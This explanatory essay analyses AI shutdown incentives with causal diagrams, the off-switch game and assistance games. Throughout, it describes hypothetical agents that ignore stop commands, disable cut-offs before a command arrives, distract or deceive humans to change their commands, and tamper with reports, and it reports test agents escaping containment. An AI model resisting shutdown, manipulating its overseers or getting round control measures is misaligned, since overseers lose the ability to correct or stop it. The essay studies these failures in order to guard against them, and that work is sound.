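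### Knowing the graph

These results depend on the diagram having the right arrows, and a single missing arrow can reverse them. Suppose the chatbot in (a) also receives ratings, and people who ask it to stop and get ignored rate it badly. If the ratings count towards its reward, there is a path from H to R that doesn't go through the decision, and H becomes requisite. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. One example may be a chatbot that can open a new window out of reach of the old stop button, since the link from the command to the decision exists only until the chatbot opens that window.

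Finding the requisite observations requires only a graph that represents the statistical relationships correctly, but the last step, following arrows from X to the decision, requires the arrows to show real causation. If a modeller drew the arrow in (c) from H to L instead of from L to H, the test would still correctly identify H as requisite, but it would wrongly rule out a response incentive on L.

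Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal relationships because they follow from design choices. That settles the result for H under (a) and (b), which depends only on how the designers wrote the reward. Under (c), the result also depends on the arrow from L to H, which no design choice guarantees.

Carey and colleagues report that John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, in a 2019 paper on how people adapt to the classifiers that judge them, argued that inferring incentives by any method requires causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious, and list as an open question which kinds of incentive strictly require a causal model. Response incentives do require one, because reversing the arrow between L and H gives a diagram that fits the same data but changes whether there is a response incentive on L.

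## Why safe shutdown requires a response to the command

Checking a diagram for a response incentive on the stop command is useful only if a safe agent has to respond to that command. Everitt and colleagues suggest only that the incentive "may be desirable". Carey makes the stronger claim that if an agent has the option to shut down, safe behaviour requires obedience, which requires the agent to respond to any shutdown instruction. This claim follows from the definitions if we also assume that the command works only through the agent's decision and that the agent sometimes continues.

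### Deriving the claim

Carey and Everitt define obedience by whether shutdown happens, not by what the agent decides. Let S = 0 mean that the system has shut down, along with any other agents it has set to work. A policy π is obedient if

$$P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The definition uses an intervention, so it covers stop commands whether or not the human would have given them in the circumstances. The derivation has four steps.

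1. Suppose the command H can affect S only through the decision D, so that every directed path from H to S passes through D. This is true of the four-variable example, where the system shuts down exactly when the agent chooses to stop (S = D).
2. Suppose also that the policy does not respond to H. Then $D_{H=0}(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)$ in all circumstances ε.
3. A forced stop command therefore leaves the decision unchanged. Since the command has no other route to shutdown, $S_{H=0}(\varepsilon) = S(\varepsilon)$ as well.
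4. If the policy is obedient, $S_{H=0} = 0$ with probability 1. By step 3, S = 0 with probability 1 even without the intervention.

An obedient policy that doesn't respond to the command therefore shuts the system down every time, whatever the human says. So an obedient policy that ever lets the system keep running must respond to the command.

This argument holds even if the policy isn't optimal and the human's commands aren't sensible, so it applies to a half-trained chatbot or a hand-written program as much as to an ideal agent.

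Obedience requires much more than responding to the command. A policy responds to H if changing H changes its decision in at least one circumstance, but an obedient policy must change its decision in almost every circumstance in which it would otherwise have continued. Suppose continuing is good for the human 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and the human gives the correct command 90% of the time (q = 0.9). An agent that does as commanded continues 66% of the time, and it must stop in all of those cases if the command is forced to be "stop". The agent from the earlier example that obeys only on inspection days responds to the command but is far from obedient.

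### When the incentive is missing

If the command has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it. By the derivation, that policy either always stops or is disobedient. It also scores as well as any other policy, so training for the objective does not discourage it.

Objective (a) rewards continuing (R = D), so stopping after either command lowers the agent's payoff. As long as both commands sometimes occur, the agent's only optimal policy is to always continue.

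Here are the expected values of the agent's payoff R and the human's utility U for the four deterministic policies, with q = 0.9:

| Policy | R, p = 0.7 | U, p = 0.7 | R, p = 0.3 | U, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Do as commanded | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 0.34 | −0.20 | 0.66 | −0.60 |

When continuing is usually good (p = 0.7), the optimal agent gives the human 0.4, while an obedient agent would give 0.6. The human is still better off than without the agent. When continuing is usually harmful (p = 0.3), the optimal agent gives the human −0.4, so the human would have been better off never switching it on.

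If the agent ignores the human's commands, the human loses q − p, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. By obeying, the agent would lose 0.34 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, because that is how often the human says stop. Both losses grow as continuing becomes harmful more often, so the agent has the most to lose by obeying when the human most needs it to obey. At p = 0.3, an agent that does the opposite of what the human says earns a higher reward than one that obeys.

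Better human oversight wouldn't help unless the designers also changed the agent's objective. Even if the human never made a mistake (q = 1), the agent trained on (a) would still give them −0.4 at p = 0.3, while an obedient agent would give them 0.3.

A missing response incentive is not always this harmful. Under objective (c), where the agent receives the human's true utility, obeying and always continuing tie at p = q = 0.9, and training may well produce the obedient policy. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, obeying ties with always stopping instead, because a "continue" command is as likely to be a slip as to be correct. The command still has no response incentive, because always stopping is optimal and ignores the command, but every optimal policy stops when the human says stop.

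### One policy or every optimal policy

The derivation supports two claims that are easy to confuse. In both, "useful" means only that the agent sometimes continues, and the command has an effect only through the agent's decision.

- **A claim about one policy:** a policy can be obedient and useful only if it responds to the command.
- **A claim about an objective:** all the optimal policies can be obedient and useful only if the command has a response incentive.

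The claim about an objective follows from applying the claim about one policy to every optimal policy. But the two claims need different evidence. We can show that a particular agent responds to the command by rerunning its decisions with only the command changed, without knowing its reward. Whether there is a response incentive depends on the objective and the causal model.

Testing an agent's behaviour and analysing its incentives can't replace each other. If an agent obeys in every test although its objective gives it no incentive to, more training on the same objective could make it ignore the command without lowering its score. A half-trained agent under objective (a) might still stop when told to, perhaps because of something it learned earlier, but we should expect further training on (a) to gradually remove that habit.

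### A cut-off that bypasses the agent

The derivation fails at step 1 if the command can shut the system down directly. Carey and Everitt allow for this in their model, where a human may "pull the plug" on a robot and override its decision. The graph then has a path from H to S that doesn't pass through D. Shutdown can be certain after a stop command even if the agent would have chosen to continue.

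OpenAI has built a cut-off of this kind for its research models. *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating any output for that job. Control Room refuses every further request once someone has stopped the job, and it refuses all requests if the service itself goes down. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores permissions temporarily to cope with the volume of requests.

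The model doesn't control any of this. OpenAI also put the check in the layer that every request has to pass through, rather than in the code for individual experiments, which many different people write and often change. For a job that depends entirely on new output from the model, this setup is an exception to the claim that safe shutdown requires a response.

But the exception is limited, because stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop its effects. Carey and Everitt point out that a direct switch-off may be ineffective if the system has outsourced its work to other agents. For example, a program that a model had started on another company's server would keep running after the model stopped producing output, so by their definition the system would not have shut down.

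A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, where the operators would want the agent to hand back control in an orderly way. To do that, the agent has to act differently once it receives the command, so safe shutdown again requires a response.

A cut-off also works only after a person or monitoring system triggers it. In September 2026, a training run that a monitor had flagged did not stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

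The most serious problem is that a capable agent may have reason to undermine the cut-off. Suppose an agent with objective (a) can disable it before any command arrives. If the agent leaves the cut-off alone, it keeps running only when the human says continue, so its expected payoff is 0.66 at p = 0.7 and 0.34 at p = 0.3. If it disables the cut-off, its payoff is 1. Disabling the cut-off therefore gains the agent 0.34 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, exactly what it would lose by obeying. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown, meaning a reason to influence shutdown as a means to a higher payoff.

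The cut-off thus removes the need for the agent to respond to the command, but the agent still has a reason to stay on. The conflict now arises at an earlier decision, which the agent makes before the human gives the command. Whether the agent can get around the cut-off depends on its abilities, and the causal diagram can't show this unless the modeller already knows which ways around the cut-off exist.

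Recent incidents suggest that developers shouldn't assume the cut-off is secure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI agents under test broke out of containment earlier in 2026, gained unauthorised internet access, and probed or hacked outside platforms, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers.

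These were failures of containment, not cases of a model disabling its own off switch. But a model that can escape its sandbox may also be able to run processes that the switch can't stop. TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware* reports a related concern from Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who argues that much safety work is done in software on the assumption that people can shut off the hardware.

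OpenAI treats the cut-off as one protection among several. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As a model gains broader access in deployment, OpenAI relies increasingly on the model's alignment, together with controls on the surrounding system. This order seems right, because the more places an agent can act in, the harder it is to build a switch that covers them all, and the more safety depends on how the agent responds when someone tells it to stop.

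### An agent that always stops

An agent that always stops is obedient without responding to anything. The derivation does not rule out such an agent, and neither does Carey and Everitt's standard for a beneficial policy, which requires only that the human's expected utility not be negative. In the four-variable example, always stopping gives the human an expected utility of 0, which meets this standard.

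An agent that always stops provides none of the benefit it was built for. At p = 0.7, the human forgoes the 0.6 that an obedient agent would have provided. The example assumes that stopping is worth 0, but in other settings always stopping could do harm. A controller that shuts down an electricity network whenever someone turns the controller on obeys every command to stop, but it also cuts off people's power.

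### An agent that stops at the right times without listening

Suppose instead that the agent can see L, whether continuing is really good for the human, and continues exactly when it is. This agent doesn't need the command. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.9 it gives the human 0.3, more than the 0.2 from an agent that only follows commands, because the human's mistakes don't affect it. It also works when nobody is watching. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human's information shows that it should.

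The agent is nevertheless disobedient, though ordinary records may not reveal this. If the human never makes a mistake, every command agrees with L, so the agent's behaviour matches every command it receives. But if someone forced a stop command when continuing was good, the agent would continue. Carey and Everitt distinguish full obedience from obedience "on distribution", which covers only the commands that actually occur. The derivation needs full obedience, because an agent can be obedient on distribution without responding to the command at all.

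A human cannot correct an agent that does not respond to commands. Carey and Everitt want corrective instructions because AI systems can have errors in their beliefs, objectives or behaviour. Suppose the agent can't see L itself but forms a judgement about it that is correct with probability r, both when continuing is good and when it is bad. If it acts on that judgement alone, the human's expected utility is p + r − 1, compared with p + q − 1 from an agent that does as commanded. When p = 0.3, an agent with r = 0.6 that acts on its judgement alone gives the human an expected utility of −0.1, and a human who foresees the harm cannot prevent it by telling the agent to stop.

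Ignoring the command is thus better for the human only if the agent's judgement is more reliable than the human's (r > q). The agent's confidence is poor evidence of this, since an error that distorts its judgement may also distort its estimate of that judgement's reliability.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must obey every stop command it receives if its decision determines whether it shuts down, it doesn't always shut down, and a stop command always leaves some chance that stopping is needed. They also assume caution, meaning that shutting the agent down would leave the human with non-negative expected utility. The agent has to stop whenever stopping is needed, so if it can't tell those cases from the others in which the human says stop, it has to stop in all of them. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is certain about L, whether or not its certainty is justified.

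A designer could also have the agent use its own judgement and still obey, so that it continues only if both it and the human favour continuing. If the agent sees L perfectly, this gives the human 0.27 at p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, slightly less than the 0.30 from ignoring the command, because the agent also obeys mistaken stop commands. If its judgement is correct only 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the human's, obeying raises the human's utility by about 0.23, from −0.10 to 0.13. Obeying therefore protects the human against the agent's poor judgement, but lowers the human's utility by 0.03 if that judgement is perfect. An agent that maximises the human's utility and is certain it sees L correctly has no reason to accept that loss.

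## When an optimal agent has reason to obey

An agent that cannot see whether continuing is good for the human has to treat a stop command as evidence. Under objective (c) the agent receives the human's true utility (R = D × L), so it should stop if the command makes harm more likely than benefit. That depends on two numbers: p, the probability that continuing is good, and q, the probability that the human gives the correct command. The four deterministic policies have these expected payoffs:

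| Policy | Expected payoff under (c) |
|---|---|
| Always continue | p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 |
| Do as commanded | pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1 |
| Always stop | 0 |
| Do the opposite | p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q |

Obeying beats always continuing if p + q − 1 > 2p − 1, which simplifies to q > p. It beats always stopping if q > 1 − p, and it beats doing the opposite if q > ½. When continuing is usually good (p > ½), q > p guarantees the other two conditions. Obeying is then the only optimal policy exactly when the human's reliability, q, exceeds the agent's prior probability, p, that continuing is good.

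Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. After a stop command, the probability that continuing is good is

$$P(L=+1 \mid H=0) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q},$$

and this is below one half exactly when q > p.

When p = 0.7, as before, and q = 0.9, obeying yields 0.6 and ignoring the command yields 0.4. A stop command lowers the probability that continuing is good from 70% to 21%, so the agent stops. If the human is right only 60% of the time, obeying yields 0.3 and ignoring the command still yields 0.4. A stop command then lowers the probability only to 61%, so the agent continues. The command has a response incentive only in the first case, although the graph is the same in both.

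If continuing is usually harmful (p < ½), the agent does best by obeying only when q > 1 − p. If q is somewhat lower than that, the agent always stops. Once q is below both p and 1 − p, it does best by doing the opposite of what the human tells it.

These thresholds assume that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit. Suppose instead that continuing harms the human by 10 when it is bad and benefits them by 1 when it is good. At p = 0.7, the agent now stops on command if q is above 0.19, but continues on command only if q is above 0.81. Between those values, it stops whatever the command. Raising the possible harm therefore lowers the q needed for the agent to obey a command to stop, but raises the q needed for it to obey a command to continue.

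The example also assumes that the human errs at the same rate in both directions, but real errors may be lopsided. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that deferring to people works well only if they can judge when to shut a system down and then do so, and they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits instead. This temptation leads to missing stop commands more than to needless ones. Suppose that p = 0.9 and the human says stop in half of the harmful cases but in only 1% of the harmless ones. A stop command then comes from a harmful case 85% of the time, so the agent obeys it. But in the other half of the harmful cases, the human says nothing and the agent has no command to obey.

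### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* reaches the same condition for a robot that chooses before the human has said anything. The robot can act at once, which is worth $U_a$ to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for approval. Its objective is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows $U_a$.

Let h(u) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth u. The robot's incentive to wait is what it gains over the better of the other two options:

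$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}.$$

A perfectly rational human allows every action with positive value and blocks every action with negative value. Waiting for the human therefore avoids the harmful cases if the robot would otherwise have acted, and keeps the beneficial ones if it would otherwise have switched itself off. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good does slightly better by leaving the switch alone.

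The argument works only if the human's choice depends on $U_a$. If the switch were pressed at random, the robot's expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of the expected payoffs from acting and switching off, so it could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

In the four-variable example, $U_a$ is L, and the human allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q. For p above one half, Δ is q − p. When q > p, an agent under (c) therefore gains nothing by disabling a cut-off in advance, unlike the agent under (a).

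This result depends on the robot's uncertainty about $U_a$. A robot that is certain of $U_a$ gains nothing from the human's choice and loses something if the human might choose wrongly, so waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. In the example, a robot certain that continuing is good has p = 1, and q cannot exceed 1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is also necessary under several models of a fallible human, including some with multidimensional payoffs, and concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

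It isn't sufficient, because a fallible human may still know too little to be worth waiting for. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would do better not to offer the toddler an off switch. To make this precise, the paper assumes that the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake: $h(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u/\beta})$, where a larger β means more errors. Then

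$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[h'(U_a)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those interventions were random. The first is what it gains because they are not: it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how steeply the human's approval rises with the value of the action.

For a robot with μ = 1 and a human with β = 1, a standard deviation of 1 gives Δ ≈ −0.13, so the robot acts without asking. With the same human and the same best guess, a standard deviation of 3 gives Δ ≈ 0.60, so the robot waits.

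Designers could make the robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can lower its payoff. If p is really 0.95 and q is 0.9, an agent with accurate beliefs always continues and earns 0.90, while one built to believe p = 0.5 obeys and earns 0.85. In simulations for the same paper, the human's utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Still, losing 0.05 may be reasonable if the designers aren't sure that p is 0.95.

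Some arguments that agents will manipulate their shutdown buttons depend on the assumption that an agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tried to manipulate the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that, once a person has asked an agent to shut down, this assumption is unlikely to hold if the agent cares about human preferences, because the request is a credible signal that changes what the agent believes. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to what people want.

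### Agents that learn from orders

The game is a one-step case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows, inferring that reward from what the human does. Researchers also use the broader term "assistance game". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formulates the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human's message contains a shutdown command along with their preferences, and the robot can block the shutdown.

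Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step, estimates the human's reward from all the orders so far, and takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If its model of the human is correct, the optimal robot never does worse on average than a robot that follows every order, and the optimal robot itself follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

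A second command is enough to produce this effect in the four-variable example. Let p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, and suppose that L stays the same while the human gives several commands, each with an independent chance of a slip. After one "continue", the agent is 95% confident that continuing is good, which is higher than the human's 90% reliability. If the human then says "stop", the two commands cancel out and the agent returns to 70% confidence, so it carries on until the human says "stop" again. An agent that allowed for the possibility that continuing had become harmful in the meantime would give the latest command more weight, so designers would want its model to include that possibility.

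None of this harms the human as long as the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, in a setting with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the human. A robot whose model left out some of those features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but still did better than one that simply followed orders. They therefore recommend erring towards extra features. They also propose that the robot obey its first ten orders, even when it disagrees with them, and test whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

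Even when the human is perfectly rational, a robot can infer only so much from their behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers goals that overlap, so that every action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for a wrong one, and seeing such an action can't rule out the wrong goal. In one case, the true goal allows one optimal action, the wrong goal allows two, and the human picks at random among optimal actions. If the robot starts at even odds, it ends up only two-thirds confident in the true goal. The paper treats this limit as a source of incorrigibility, the tendency of an agent to resist correction.

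### Errors the agent cannot detect

The condition q > p applies to the agent's beliefs about p and q, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent believes that p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. It ignores the command because it expects a payoff of 0.8 from ignoring it and 0.7 from obeying. If the human really is right 80% of the time but the true p is 0.4, ignoring the command yields −0.2 and obeying would have yielded 0.2. The agent thinks each stop command is probably a mistake because it believes there is a 69% chance that continuing is good, when the real chance is 14%.

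This agent expects to hear "stop" on 26% of occasions and hears it on 56%, so it could discover its mistake by counting. But it will revise p only if its designers let it learn about p instead of fixing p in its model.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a case in which no amount of evidence helps. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot therefore values the risky action at 2 or more in either case, and chooses it whatever the human orders. The disaster happens in 5% of games and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected value is negative and the game isn't worth playing.

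Adding a shutdown option partway along the risky path changes nothing. The faulty robot can still learn from the shutdown order which situation it is in, but it would rather continue in both, so the order has no response incentive. The theorems about deference don't apply because they assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model.

Carey compares this with a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and then, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order a shutdown. Working robots yield 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This design relies on one small piece of code being right instead of the whole model of human values. It fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which shutdown is never an option. The robot then takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

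The argument is hard to rebut because people most want a shutdown command when something else in the system has gone wrong. A designer who could guarantee a correct prior and reward function would need one much less. Carey adds that fixing one kind of modelling error leaves the agent just as unresponsive when another kind occurs.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the action. *The Off-Switch Game* lists this as a limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The article *updated deference* develops this point into a general objection to using uncertainty about values to make an agent accept shutdown.

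Suppose an agent is unsure which of three utility functions is right and believes that humans know. It starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers reach for the off switch, so it concludes that it picked the wrong one. If it could only guess between the remaining two, it might do better to let the humans take over. But it can instead avoid the shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and act on what it learned. By then it is "fully updated", meaning that humans can tell it nothing more about its goal, so it has no further reason to defer to them. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

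The article argues that making the agent unable to learn the right utility function would undermine its reason to defer. If human behaviour gives the agent no information about that function, the agent has no grounds for thinking that humans would pursue it better. If no evidence of any kind could settle which function is right, the agent will act on the average of the possible utility functions, exactly as if it had a single fixed objective.

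An agent that learned human values correctly would do no harm by acting on them. The objection matters because the rule for learning values may be wrong, and an agent with a wrong rule has as much reason to resist changes to that rule as any other agent has to resist changes to its goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that an agent which starts from a broad prior should never become certain of something false, and that an agent whose idea of human utility was off by 0.1% would still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent can't be sure the human would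 allow it and should ask. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values.

We can check Russell's point about observation in the four-variable example. Suppose that after a stop command the agent could keep running just long enough to learn L, then stop if continuing is harmful. If continuing is harmful, this trial run does the human harm c, while continuing to the end would do harm 1. With a human who never errs, a stop command means that continuing is certain to be harmful, so the agent stops at once however small c is, as Russell says. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, there is a 21% chance that the command was a slip, and the agent resists it whenever c is below about 0.26, even though the trial run could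 then do up to about a quarter of the harm of continuing to the end.

The exchange ended without agreement on whether an agent can end up with a model of human values that no evidence will correct. Carey's example of a sign error suggests that it can. The example also shows that a small error can have a large effect, since one wrong sign in the code turned a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

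### When the agent and the human see different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. That is least plausible for the systems people worry about most, which may have more sensors and work much faster than a human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

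In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes the code and knows whether it is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

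Not running the code yields 0. If the assistant always asks first, a person on version 1.0 refuses, because +3 and −5 average out below zero, and a person on version 2.0 agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which yields +3 but which the person would have refused because they can't see that the code is legacy.

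If the human's observations contain everything relevant in the assistant's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never defers, as with the agent in (c) once it could see L.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. One variant has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks, and the expected payoff is 1. When the person can see the full version number, always asking yields 7/6, but running one type of code without asking and asking only about the other yields 4/3. The person's new knowledge makes their answer about the second type so useful that the assistant does better by asking only about that type.

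Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss, but if it can share only part of this, it may defer less than if it couldn't communicate at all. All these results assume a single round in which asking carries no penalty. They also assume that the payoff captures what the human wants, so the human benefits when the assistant bypasses them. Garber and colleagues doubt that the payoff will capture everything. If it doesn't, the assistant has the same reason to act alone, but the human doesn't get the same benefit.

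### Conditions for the right shutdowns

Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever the human's information shows that it should, provided that four conditions hold:

- The agent's observations reveal the human's values.
- The agent's decision determines whether shutdown happens.
- The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.
- The agent knows whatever the human observed.

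The four-variable example meets all of them under objective (c) if the human never errs, because the command then reveals L. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the example no longer meets them all. The agent obeys every command, but in one harmful case out of ten the human mistakenly says continue, and the agent continues.

The conditions are hard to meet, and most objections to CIRL concern one of them. A wrong prior or reward function violates the first, a human who panics violates the third, and a human with private information violates the fourth. Even when all four hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will shut down when needed, not that it will always obey.

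In another example from Carey and Everitt, a human has one of three preferences and reports it as a command, which the agent can distort before receiving it. The human might react to this tampering in either of two ways, each described by a model. If the agent has the right model, it can undo the distortion, and it does slightly better by tampering than by leaving the human alone. So it tampers, and decodes the report using whichever model it thinks more likely. If that model is wrong, the human's expected utility is −2/3, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. An agent that followed the undistorted report would have achieved 2/3 under either model.

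## Why responding to the command is not enough

An agent that distorts the human's commands and then decodes them responds to every command, as do many other agents that nobody would want to run. In each case below, the agent has a response incentive on H, but the human still fares badly. Unless stated otherwise, continuing is good for the human 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and the human gives the correct command 90% of the time (q = 0.9). With these values, an agent that obeys the command gives the human an expected utility of 0.20.

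### Agents that respond badly

A chatbot rewarded for each minute of conversation can have an incentive to respond to a request to stop, because the request shows that the user is about to leave. Suppose a normal reply keeps a contented user for ten more minutes but keeps a user who has asked to stop for only one. A pleading reply keeps the user who has asked to stop for five minutes, but annoys the contented user, who leaves after eight. The only optimal policy is to plead when asked to stop and reply normally otherwise, so the chatbot responds to every such request by trying harder to prolong the conversation.

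An agent may also obey only in some circumstances. The earlier agent obeys when an inspector is present and continues regardless on all other days, so a developer who tested it only during inspections would see it obey every time.

### Influencing the command

Suppose the designers instead reward obedience. The agent gets 1 for continuing after "continue", 0 for stopping, and −1 for continuing after "stop". As long as both commands sometimes occur, its only optimal policy at this decision is to obey.

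But suppose the agent also makes an earlier decision, D₁. It can leave the human alone, or it can distract them, which turns half of the stop commands they would have given into "continue". The agent gets to continue 34% of the time if it leaves the human alone and 67% of the time if it distracts them. So it distracts the human and then obeys every command it receives. The human's expected utility falls from 0.20 to −0.10, because most of the lost stop commands were correct.

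Everitt and colleagues describe this kind of motive with a nested counterfactual. Let $X_d$ be the value a variable X would take if the agent made a different decision d. Then $R_{X_d}$ is the payoff the agent would receive if X had that value but the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The alternative decision affects this payoff only through X.

X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d and a possible observation o such that

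$$\mathbb{E}[R_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[R \mid o].$$

In the example, the agent's optimal choice at D₁ is to distract the human, which gives an expected payoff of 0.67. Let d be the decision to leave the human alone, so that $H_d$ is the command an undistracted human would have given. With that command, the agent's expected payoff is 0.34. Because the two payoffs differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on H.

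The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is simpler than the one for a response incentive. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision can't affect the payoff through X. If there is one, we can build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent gets its payoff only by controlling X.

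A response incentive concerns variables upstream of a decision, and an instrumental control incentive concerns variables downstream of it. The command is downstream of D₁ and upstream of the later decision whether to obey, so an agent can have both incentives on the command.

An instrumental control incentive on the command isn't always harmful. Suppose an agent receives the human's true utility, as in objective (c), and can raise the human's accuracy from 90% to 95% by warning them about problems. The agent gives these warnings because they affect the command, and the human's expected utility rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

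### Side effects

An agent can also change the command without gaining anything from the change. Suppose it gets 1 for matching the command, whichever it is, plus 0.1 for working fast. When it works fast, the human has less time to check its work, and half of the stop commands become "continue". The agent works fast for the bonus and gets 1.1. It would get the same amount if its speed had no effect on the commands, so it has no instrumental control incentive on H. The human still ends up with −0.10.

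Carey introduces impact incentives to cover such cases. They require a baseline policy π′ for comparison and a function δ that measures the distance between two values of X. There is an incentive to impact X if every optimal policy π* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X^{\pi^*}, X^{\pi'})] > c$$

for a chosen threshold c, where $X^{\pi}$ is the value X takes under policy π. In the example, let the baseline be working slowly, and let δ be 1 if the two policies lead to different commands and 0 if they lead to the same one. The expected distance is 0.33, because a third of the commands change.

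A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if both X and some utility node are downstream of the decision. X and the utility node can be on separate paths. This condition is weak, so the graph rules out far fewer impact incentives than instrumental control incentives.

Carey also discusses a test for whether an agent *intends* to influence a variable, based on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. The agent intends the influence if an alternative policy would have been just as good for it had the effect on that variable been guaranteed. The agent that distracts the human would have got the same 0.67 by leaving the human alone if it had been guaranteed the same commands, so it intends to influence the command. The fast worker doesn't, because working slowly would have got it only 1 instead of 1.1, even with the same commands.

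Whether an effect is instrumental can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the future reward from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from its action to its reward and can have an instrumental control incentive. If we treat only the part that chooses the action as the agent, its payoff is the estimate, and its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both diagrams, so it may cause the same harm whether or not the effect is classed as instrumental.

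### Does removing the incentive stop the manipulation?

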